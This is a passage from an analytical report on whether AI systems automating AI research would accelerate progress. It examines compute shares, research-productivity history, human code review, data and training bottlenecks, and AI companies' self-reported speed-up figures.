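A laboratory can also move chips from experiments to running AI researchers. OpenAI announced in *GPT‑5.6* (9 July 2026) that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months, doubling about every 27 days. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (2026), finds that use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently grown at a similar pace.

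OpenAI gave neither the starting share nor the final one. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so a hundredfold increase must have started from 1 per cent or less. The share might have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent, which would hardly affect experiments, or from 0.3 to 30 per cent, which would be a major reorganization.

OpenAI's agent use, measured in tokens, grew only about 22-fold over the same period. That figure appears to cover the whole company, and researchers increased their use faster than other staff. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, compared with 13 times for the median employee in a legal role. Larger models, which need more computation per token, could explain some of the remaining difference.

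The shift doesn't show that OpenAI gave up experiments to make room for AI researchers, because its stock of chips was growing. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips. If research compute doubled during the six months while the share for coding inference rose from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the compute left for everything else still grew by 80 per cent. This is consistent with OpenAI's September report, in which experiments per active experimenter reached their highest recorded level in August 2026. OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly, so agents can't account for all of the increase.

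The growing share of compute that goes to coding agents does not show that thinking easily replaces experiments. These agents mainly do work that people did before or had no time for. Once agents are good enough to justify the chips they use, a company starts using them whether labour and compute are complements or substitutes, and their share of compute grows very fast because it starts near zero.

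The share would say more about σ after AI systems had taken over nearly all the thinking. Let s be the fraction of research chips that run AI researchers, and e the amount of labour that one chip provides. With the CES function, the best split satisfies

s/(1 − s) = ((1 − α)/α)^σ · e^(σ−1)

where α is the weight on experiment compute. The table starts from an equal split and shows what happens when AI researchers become 100 times cheaper to run while experiments need as much compute as before.

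| σ | Best share of research chips for AI researchers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 91% |

If AI research labor and experiments are complements, the share of a laboratory's chips used to run AI researchers eventually falls as those researchers need less compute. This is the Baumol effect inside a laboratory. If the share kept rising long after AI had taken over the thinking, that would be evidence that research labor substitutes easily for experiments. The share would change less in either direction if better algorithms also reduced the compute that experiments need.

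OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. The survey covered 101 employees, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If a team with agents and 40 per cent fewer people does as well as a full team without them, agents multiply each person's labour by about 1.7. The answer about compute then implies a weight on compute of 0.54 if σ is 0.7, 0.59 if σ is 1, and 0.65 if σ is 2.58, the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two main estimates. All three weights are plausible, so we can't tell from the answers which elasticity is right. Three months is also too short for a team to redesign its work around fewer chips, so the answers are at best evidence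 about the short run.

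## Cheaper computation and research productivity since the 1950s

The history of computing covers decades of research, a longer period than a survey about giving up coding agents for three months can address. Since the 1950s, calculation, one input to research, has become almost free, yet growth in rich countries has not accelerated. People who doubt that AI will bring runaway progress often cite this history because it suggests that making one part of research far cheaper does little for research as a whole.

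### From adding clerks to microprocessors

In 1909 the Burroughs Adding Machine Company reported that a clerk took nine minutes to add up long columns of figures by hand and a minute and a half with its machine. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) uses such records and data on 253 devices to estimate the cost of computation from hand arithmetic to the computers of 2006. Its unit of computing power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80.

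Until the Second World War, computation improved by around 3 per cent a year, probably no faster than the rest of the economy. Improvement sped up around 1944, as electronic machines arrived. The table compares the median machine of each period.

| Period | Computation per dollar, relative to the 1950s |
|---|---|
| 1950s | 1 |
| 1960s | 23 |
| 1970s | 1,300 |
| 1980s | 16,000 |
| 1990s | 37 million |
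| 2000–2006 | 5.6 billion |

Computation per dollar doubled about every 18 months for half a century. Nordhaus's table gives the 1950s cost as 76.4 dollars, which must be an error for 0.764, since only the smaller number fits his growth rates and wage figures. The printed number would make the gain a hundred times larger.

The index links several generations of speed tests, which might not be consistent with one another. To check, Nordhaus had a colleague time a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a personal computer. By this test, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion times on the index. The cost of computation kept falling after 2006. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) finds that, after accounting for new types of chip and cloud computing, the decline slowed only from the mid-2010s.

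### More researchers, no faster growth

Productivity growth slowed in many countries from the mid-2000s, about a decade before computing costs began to fall more slowly. *AI and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) points out that American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. It stayed close to that trend as electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet arrived.

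Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared growth with the effort that went into it. They define

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity by dividing the growth rate of total factor productivity, averaged by decade, by the effective number of researchers. They calculate that number by dividing national investment in research, software and other intellectual products by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. In the 2017 working paper, they report that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Most of that fall reflects the extra researchers, since growth slowed by less than half.

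"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also calculates research productivity for narrower fields, using measures that suit each one. For computer chips, it uses the number of transistors on a chip, which has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

| What researchers were improving | Average yearly fall in research productivity | Time for research productivity to halve |
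|---|---|---|
| The US economy since the 1930s | 5.1% | 14 years |
| Transistors per chip | 6.8% | 10 years |
| Seed yields | about 5% | 14 years |
| Individual companies' performance | about 10% | 7 years |

Research productivity has declined similarly for seeds and for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. Company data are less reliable, but research productivity fell in more than 85 per cent of the companies sampled.

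These numbers depend on treating percentage growth as the natural measure of research output. In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentator asks why that should be the benchmark. Suppose plant breeders add two bushels per acre to the maize yield every year. When the yield has doubled, their percentage gain and measured research productivity have both halved, although they still add two bushels a year. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

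### Which matrix to invert

Charles Jones explains the puzzle by weak links. A person today has 100 million times more transistors on their desk than people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times more productive. The weak links in his example are tasks that people still do, such as deciding which matrix the computer should invert and which hypothesis to test.

A matrix is a table of numbers, and inverting one is a routine step in statistics. Inverting a matrix with 20 rows and 20 columns takes about 8,000 multiplications and nearly as many additions. At the speeds Nordhaus assumes for hand calculation, that is about 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks. If choosing the variables, collecting the data and interpreting the answer take another five weeks, a computer can at most halve the length of the project. A typical 1950s machine would have done the inversion in about six seconds,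 so faster computers since then could shorten the project by only about six more seconds.

Cheaper calculation led researchers to attempt larger problems, so the true gain exceeds a factor of two. But the thousandth regression on the same data is usually much less useful than the first.

### What the share of spending on computers can show

Jones supports this account with the share of national income that pays for computers, which rose from about 2.5 to 3.1 per cent of GDP in the 1990s and has since fallen from 3 to 2 per cent. A chart in Jones's May 2026 slides, with a scale from 3 to 4.5, shows information technology at a few per cent of value added since 1985. The two series differ in level, but Jones interprets both to mean that although computers are everywhere, their share has shrunk because their prices have fallen faster than their quantity has grown since 2000.

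If computers are complements to other inputs, their share of spending should fall as they get cheaper, but the size of the fall also matters. Official price indexes for computers, which Nordhaus compares with his own, imply that computer prices fell roughly 100-fold over 25 years relative to other prices. Suppose computers had kept that pace since 2000 while doing a fixed set of tasks. Under the CES function, s/(1 − s), where s is their share of spending, is proportional to their relative price raised to the power 1 − σ.

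| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Computers' share after 25 years, starting from 3% |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 3% |

The share fell only to about 2 per cent, which fits an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.9, far above the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. An elasticity of 0.3 can still fit if computers now do about 17 times as many tasks as before, weighted by importance. This is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's model, in which most gains come from automating new tasks. We can't tell from the share alone which elasticity is right, although the two imply very different ceilings.

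The share also gives a rough estimate of how much the falling price of computers added to growth. An input that absorbs 3 per cent of spending and gets about 19 per cent cheaper each year adds 0.03 × 19, or a little over half a percentage point a year, whatever the elasticity. This is about a quarter of America's 2 per cent annual growth. Computers may therefore have contributed substantially to growth without accelerating it, because growth would have accelerated only if the product of the share and the rate of price decline had kept rising.

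### Other explanations for the same record

Official statistics may have missed some of the gains. Nordhaus finds that the cost of computation fell by about 51 per cent a year between 1969 and 2005, in logarithmic terms, while the official price of computers fell by about 19 per cent. Part of this gap is justified because buyers pay for more than computation. In late 2005, an $809 computer contained a $218 processor.

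Measurement error would explain the productivity slowdown after 2004 only if it had grown a great deal. Marginal Revolution's *Productivity slowdown or measurement problem?* (2016) reports Chad Syverson's estimate that the slowdown had cost the United States $2.7 trillion in output. To make up for that loss, the benefit consumers get from information technology beyond what they pay would have to be five times as large as measured. Byrne et al. (2016) also find that unmeasured gains outside the market are too small to offset the slowdown.

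Measurement error is even less able to explain the fall in research productivity. If each researcher had remained as productive as in the 1930s, growth would have risen 23-fold, so even a starting rate of 1 per cent a year would have become 23 per cent. Research productivity also falls when output is measured by transistor counts, crop yields or death rates, which don't depend on price statistics.

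A better rival explanation is that ideas are getting harder to find, and Jones himself uses it. In his 2025 talk he suggests that growth would have slowed without each new general invention, and that AI may be the next one, keeping growth at 2 per cent for another 50 years. On this view, cheap computation did help research by offsetting its rising difficulty. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by wages, not by the price of computers, so any benefit from cheaper machines should raise their measure of research productivity. That measure rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, but over the whole period the downward pressure was much stronger.

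Falling research productivity does not by itself rule out an explosion. Under Moore's law, chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year while research effort grew by 6.8 per cent. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, and Forethought uses this figure as the returns to research, r, for chip technology. Sceptics cite the 18-fold rise in chip researchers, but returns in that field are very high. For the whole economy, total factor productivity growth of 1.2 per cent a year and effort growth of 4.3 per cent give an r of about 0.3. Research productivity fell in both cases, but only the economy-wide value is below 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration once AI does the research.

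The remaining explanation is that computers automated only a narrow range of research tasks. This agrees with Jones's weak-links account of the past, but the future may differ because AI may reach tasks that earlier computers could not. In an earlier abstract of his 2026 essay, Jones writes that automating intelligence itself "arguably has broader effects than electricity or semiconductors". In his talk, he describes spending a couple of hours at a whiteboard solving a growth model, then giving the same problem to OpenAI's o1 Pro, which produced five pages of correct equations in five minutes. He says he was lucky that first time, because the model also makes mistakes.

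Earlier computers could evaluate Jones's equations but could not derive them from a description of the problem. The range of research tasks that computers can do has therefore widened, although Jones still chose the problem, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed mainly at choosing and judging experiments. Cheap computation helped to widen this range, because companies train language models with amounts of computation that nobody could have afforded in the 1990s. An assessment of computers written in 2010 would have missed this delayed effect.

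Comparing fields of research could help separate these explanations. If weak links are the cause, fields where calculation once filled most of the working day should have had a burst of progress when computers arrived, then returned to their old path, while fields with little calculation should have had no burst. If ideas get harder to find and cheap calculation matters little, research productivity should have declined similarly in both groups. Bloom and colleagues did not choose their cases for this comparison. Records of how scientists divided their time would also help, because under the weak-link explanation calculation's share of working hours should have shrunk almost to nothing while other tasks took as long as before.

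Researchers could test whether AI differs from earlier computing by studying fields where it has taken over choosing questions and judging results as well as calculation. If research productivity rises in those fields and keeps rising as AI takes on more tasks, the record since the 1950s was a poor guide to AI's effects. AI companies' measurements of how much AI speeds up their own research are an early version of this test.

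### How far the record applies to AI research

Computers account for a few per cent of spending in the whole economy, but compute may account for about two thirds of an AI company's research spending. If computation per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year, an AI company with a constant budget gains about 17 per cent more research effort a year from cheaper chips alone, compared with about half a percentage point for the whole economy. Steady growth in national income is therefore weak evidence about a field in which computation is a main input.

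The scarce input is also different, because calculation has become abundant since the 1950s while thinking stayed scarce, and automated AI research would reverse this. An AI researcher might choose thousands of matrices in a minute and then wait for chips to invert them. The elasticity of substitution is the same whichever input is scarce, so a good historical estimate for research would apply to the new case. Jones's shares can't provide that estimate, because they compare computers with everything else in the economy. In AI companies, by contrast, compute's share of spending has risen, but Whitfill and Wu's data don't make clear why.

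## Human judgement, approval, data and physical steps

An AI company with all the chips it wanted would still need people to judge results, data to train on, buildings and electricity for the chips, and permission to proceed. Some limits are technical, such as the months a training run takes. Others, such as a rule that a person must approve every change, last only as long as the company keeps them.

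### Review when code becomes cheap

Software developers submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the shared code. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company makes customer-support software, but AI research has the same problem of checking work that arrives faster than people can read it.

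| | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but AI may not have caused all of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, and estimated that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5. Two stricter methods gave increases of only 14 and 18 per cent, and the 18 per cent figure could be due to chance. He and colleagues think these two methods understate gains that grow with use.

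Total volume rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so human review did not cap what the company merged, but it did cap what people read carefully. Commented reviews (volume multiplied by the share with comments) rose about 1.7-fold in total, or 1.1-fold per reviewer. Most of the additional pull requests were approved without comments. If the company had required comments on 39 per cent of pull requests, and reviewers had no more time to give, volume could have risen only 1.7-fold.

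Dropping that standard caused no obvious harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures miss slow damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain. They would be even less informative in AI research, where a flawed evaluation may produce a plausible number and never lead anyone to reverse the change.

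Public code for AI research shows a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories from 224 organisations. By the end of the period, 17 per cent of pull requests carried traces of AI authorship. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the rest, and the rate for AI-written requests was typically about 8 points lower. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat AI-written code. Among the heaviest automators ("fleet operators"), the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Companies keep their most valuable research code private, and they may review it more strictly.

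AI-written code also takes somewhat more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-generated code. He et al. found no extra rounds, but about 9 per cent more comments and a 20 per cent longer wait between the first human review and the merge. These increases are small compared with a threefold rise in the number of changes.

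### From lines of code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, matching each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the rise to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. Releases, the packaged versions that users can install, rose by only 30 per cent. Agents working alone cannot publish releases, so they don't directly add to that figure.

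Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a chain of stages, in which people must turn the output of each stage into the next. They fit a CES function at every stage, with one elasticity, σ, between incoming output and human effort, and one weight, θ, on the incoming output. If AI multiplies lines of code by A and human effort stays fixed, output n stages later rises by a factor of

Gₙ = [1 − θⁿ·(1 − A^ρ)]^(1/ρ)

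The values θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 best match the autocomplete data and give a substitution parameter ρ of −3. The table compares the measured effects with the model's predictions, including a case in which code becomes unlimited.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Unlimited code, model | Agents alongside developers, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +228% | unlimited | +741% |
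| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +59% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +32% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +20% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +9% | +20% |

With these values, autocomplete had already produced almost all the increase in releases that faster code-writing can provide. Agents increased releases beyond that limit, which fits Demirer and colleagues' view that agents also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. Demirer and colleagues expect the bottleneck to keep moving towards the end of the chain as AI improves.

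Demirer and colleagues infer the human bottleneck from the way the gains shrink; they did not observe reviewers running out of time. They fit two parameters to five numbers from one early tool. Other causes could produce the same pattern. For example, a project that publishes a new version every month may put three times as much into each one without releasing more often. The number of new apps rose sharply on Apple's store, but total use in app stores of new apps in their first three months stayed flat or fell. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps were poor or people had no attention left for them.

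Their model also assumes that AI output has no value until a person reviews it. The company that He and colleagues studied merged about a third of its pull requests without human review. An elasticity of 0.25 may therefore describe how developers chose to work in 2022, when AI could only complete lines of code, rather than a permanent feature of software production.

### How much of AI's help gets through

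Judgement also decides which experiments to run and whether the results mean anything, the steps at which agents failed in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow projects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts all such losses into one number, χ, the fraction of AI's potential help that survives evaluation, testing and integration into the next system. AI progress amplifies itself when

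R = χ·a/h

is above 1. Here a is how strongly better AI would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way, and h is how quickly further progress gets harder.

If a is 1.5 times h, then χ has to be above two thirds. A laboratory might meet that condition when agents produce a few results a day but fail it when they produce thousands, because reviewers then reach a smaller fraction of them. Burtsev notes that human review, experimental capacity and secure places to run untrusted code can all become bottlenecks in this way. He also argues that people can stay involved without lowering χ much if they evaluate AI's work efficiently. AI reviewers could raise χ if they don't share the blind spots of the systems they review.

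Nobody has measured χ in a laboratory. It may be hard to measure partly because merged work can include changes that nobody examined, as it did at the company in He and colleagues' study. Counting all of those changes as successful would overstate χ.

### Is algorithmic progress really data progress?

In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, data helps turn algorithms and training compute into a capable system. AI researchers could therefore keep finding better algorithms while the systems they train improve little because they lack good data. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that the data needed for pre-training had grown about tenfold every three years since 2010, fast enough to use up human-written internet text by 2030.

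Whether this would stop an explosion depends partly on where past gains came from. Forecasters usually credit algorithms with any progress that growth in compute doesn't explain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer because this remainder includes better data. Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that data accounts for a large part of the remainder. His main example is Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which he considers almost identical in design to Meta's older Llama 2 but far more capable. He credits larger datasets that developers aimed at the skills people test for the improvement.

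Such data takes human effort to produce. Millidge noted that two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each have revenues of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from AI laboratories. Doctors and scientists write questions and worked answers, and engineers build copies of popular websites where models can practise. He took the need for so much hand-made material as a sign that AI still learns poorly by itself, and moved his forecast of when AI will match people slightly later. He also admitted that he had given little detailed evidence, and proposed a test in which old and new model designs are trained on old and new data with the same compute.

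*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a small version of this test, which combined publicly known model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest size trained, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Measured in doublings of compute efficiency, data provided about two thirds of the gain.

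Multiplying the two factors gives 44, but the measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, so the savings in compute evidently overlap. The experimenters call the two gains mostly independent, but they are referring to test scores, where adding the two effects explains 88 per cent of the variation. The models were also tiny. Large models may need less careful filtering, and many model improvements are meant to make huge training runs possible, a benefit that small tests can't measure.

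*Algorithmic progress in language models* supports a more optimistic view. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year, and it separates this gain into effective model size and effective data. Cunningham and colleagues cite it for the claim that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that a better algorithm learns from a dataset as if the dataset were larger. If the whole gain augmented data, it would outpace the 2.15-fold yearly growth in data needs that the safety report's figure implies. If only half of it did, counted in doublings, companies would still need about 1.3 times as much real data each year.

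These positions conflict less than they appear to. Millidge describes better data, while the data-augmenting claim concerns better use of the same data, and a measure based on the gains that compute doesn't explain can mix the two. Gundlach and colleagues offer a third account. They attribute most of the gains at large scale to the switch to the transformer, and describe long periods of small refinements between rare changes in design. If they are right, neither data work nor ordinary algorithmic work would explain most past progress, and AI researchers would have to find the next such change.

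### What could relieve a shortage of data

Much data work looks easy to automate. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could try many ways of filtering a dataset and keep whichever trains the best model. The article also warns that most datasets it tested were selected from one collection of web pages, and that better selection from a fixed collection must eventually stop helping.

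Companies can also generate new data. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can make its performance stall or degenerate, though several methods of selecting and mixing the output have worked. It expects simulated practice environments to grow in step with compute wherever good simulators exist. The safety report found that synthetic data works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. In AI research, a program can check code but not the choice of research questions.

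Generating synthetic data often eases a data shortage by using more compute, which leaves fewer chips for experiments. Data about the physical world, such as laboratory results, still arrives only as fast as someone collects it.

*Data-Driven Automation* shows how data could make the last stage of automation slow even if nothing stops it. In the model, data improves machines' performance on the tasks they already do and helps them take over new ones. Where the economy approaches full automation, the share of tasks left to people falls as a power of time. For example, if the share is inversely proportional to time and is 10 per cent after five years, it reaches 5 per cent after ten years and 1 per cent after fifty. If it instead halved every five years, it would fall from 10 to 1 per cent in about 17 years.

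The model covers the whole economy, and the exponent in this example is illustrative. Automation could move faster in AI research because the work is recorded digitally and one company can see most of it. But if the last tasks to be automated produce little data to learn from, as choosing a research direction may, people would keep doing them for longer than a constant rate of automation suggests.

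### Waiting for training runs and buildings

Some steps take time however much intelligence a company applies to them. An improvement speeds up research only after it has entered a new model, and that model has to be trained, tested and put to work first. Burtsev calculates what this delay does when R is above 1. As other research becomes very fast, the extra capability that began with one improvement grows at a rate that approaches

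ln R / τ

where τ is the delay. Its doubling time therefore cannot fall below τ·ln 2 / ln R.

| Delay before an improvement helps research | Shortest doubling time, R = 1.2 | R = 1.5 | R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 46 months | 21 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 23 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 11 months | 5 months | 3 months |

Companies can shorten the delay by training smaller models or by improving the software around a finished one, as Eth and Davidson suggest. The limit is technical, but its size depends on how a company chooses to develop its next system.

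Chip plants, data centres and power stations take much longer. Suppose a chip plant takes three years, including six months of planning and design. AI that did that work instantly would cut the total to two and a half years, a speedup of 1.2. To do better, companies would have to pour concrete and install machines faster, which would require robots, more workers or simpler buildings. They could also start many plants at once, which would raise later output but wouldn't finish the first one any sooner.

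These delays affect the argument about a software intelligence explosion only indirectly, because that argument concerns existing chips. Burtsev likewise treats physical infrastructure as a limit on how much capability a company can deploy, separate from the condition for self-amplification. If experiments need more chips as research advances, however, slow construction would also lower the returns to AI research itself. Cunningham and colleagues give this concern some support, noting that past algorithmic progress depended on growing compute and that shortages of power or capital may slow that growth.

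A power line takes time to build, and it may also need a permit decision that a government could make faster. AI might prepare the application in an hour, but officials would still decide when to answer.

### Limits that people choose

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI's ability to do research from its actual use. AI could match human researchers at equal cost while companies still employed people because of regulation or slow adoption. They add that political and regulatory limits could substantially slow deployment even if the technical conditions for self-sustaining acceleration were met.

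OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training in 2026. OpenAI's two-week summer pause covered only part of its reinforcement learning, and its August restriction on Astra mostly moved chips to other models. A September 2026 call to require safety cases before large training runs continue goes further. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

A step of fixed length takes up a larger share of the total time as other work speeds up. Suppose a company takes 26 weeks to develop each model, including two weeks for approval. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, the cycle shrinks to 4.4 weeks, and approval takes up nearly half of it. The overall speedup is 5.9, and it can't exceed 13 while approval takes two weeks. A safety case could take much longer than that, because testers may need to run new experiments first. AI could draft the document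 quickly, but if people have to understand it before they approve it, their reading speed would again limit the process.

A rule of this kind binds only while someone enforces it, and competition makes it harder to keep. Figures from He and colleagues' company give a rough idea of how much harder. A company that kept its old standard of commented review would have raised its pull request volume 1.7-fold, while a rival that let the standard slip would have raised it 3.1-fold and produced almost twice as much. Pull requests are a poor measure of progress in AI, and careless review may hurt the rival later. But the gain in volume is visible immediately, while the harm may take years to appear or never be traced to the missing review.

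A rule that binds every competitor removes this relative disadvantage. It still slows them all, so each would gain by evading it. A national law also does not bind foreign companies. An outside evaluator could make a rule harder to drop quietly, but the government or the companies would have to keep giving the evaluator access.

Under some conditions in Burtsev's model, restraint by one company could matter even if others continue. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from the other's, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Their joint R is 1.1, so progress amplifies itself, although neither laboratory could sustain this alone. If one adopts a permanent rule that halves its use of AI-made improvements from both sources, the joint R falls to about 0.86. A temporary pause would only delay the process if the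 laboratories then went back to using the same share of improvements as before. If the other laboratory already had an R of 1.2 from its own work, no rule at the first could bring the joint R below 1.

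## What AI labs' own records show about speed-up

If bottlenecks set the pace of AI research, AI should make single tasks many times faster but a company's overall progress only a little faster. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures that can be compared with this prediction, but they chose which ones to release and measured nearly all of them themselves, often with their own models as judges. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on such patchy, voluntary releases.

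### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, contains most of the company's measurements. In September the company added an index of how much of its research Claude carries out, and Raj's *AI is now building AI* gives the results. The last row of the table comes from the July 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic produced every figure in the table.

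| What Anthropic measured | Result | Compared with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of code that trains a small model, after Claude rewrites it | About 52 times faster (April 2026) | The starting code | Depends on how inefficient the starting code was |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times as much (second quarter of 2026) | 2024 | Counts lines, whatever their value |
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% (May 2026) | Low single digits before February 2025 | Incomplete tracking of who wrote what |
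| Researchers' output with AI, by their own estimate | About 4 times as much (March 2026) | Their guess at their output without AI | People may overestimate the help |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% (August 2026) | Under 1% in February | Claude models gave the ratings |
| Overall effect on AI development | Below Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration (July 2026) | The company's own threshold | A company's judgement of itself |

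In Anthropic's training-code test, which it repeats with every new model, Claude must make working code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up.

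If Anthropic's engineers each merge 8 times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes at least 80 per cent of it, the rest is at most 1.6 times what each engineer merged in 2024. Most of the increase therefore comes from Claude. Some of Claude's code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Few companies would have assigned someone to those fixes for four years, so the estimate doesn't mean that research moved four years ahead. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

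The fourfold estimate is the median answer from 130 research employees, who compared working with Mythos Preview to working without any AI on projects they would have done anyway. In an earlier survey, Anthropic employees reported a productivity gain of 50 per cent. Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reported a median twofold gain, according to a post by Hjalmar Wijk reproduced in *wunan's shortform*. Wijk suspected that these reports were inflated. The estimates have risen quickly, though each comes from a different group of people. Anthropic expects the true gain in March 2026 was somewhat below fourfold.

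Anthropic's index rates research tasks on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Claude "leads" a task (level 4) if it can do most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, and "collaborates" (level 3) if it does large parts under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work is at level 3 or above, and none is at level 5, where AI works without people. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages in July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

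Suppose the index's percentages were shares of working time. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and nothing else changed, Anthropic would work about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also made the roughly 64 per cent on which it collaborates go less than 1.6 times as fast, Anthropic would still work less than twice as fast overall. The rise in Claude's share from 1 to 26 per cent in six months is therefore compatible with a modest change in overall pace.

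In the July system card, Anthropic judges that Opus 5 is not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. The company reports very large gains on some tasks but denies that AI has dramatically sped up its progress.

### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices outside customers pay.

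Hours of agent work measure effort, so OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure excludes tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. The need for intervention is consistent with the announcement, because OpenAI defines an intern as working under human direction. But it limits how much time agents can save, since a researcher has to notice when an agent goes wrong and know the task well enough to correct it.

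Agents have made technical help less of a bottleneck at OpenAI. Researchers now post fewer requests in a main internal channel for such help, and one team has stopped holding its regular sessions for troubleshooting experiments. High-level planning, however, still accounts for a minimal fraction of the text that coding agents generate. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and compute to matter more as other limits ease. It therefore expects overall progress to lag behind its measurements of agent use.

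### What fits a gain below two

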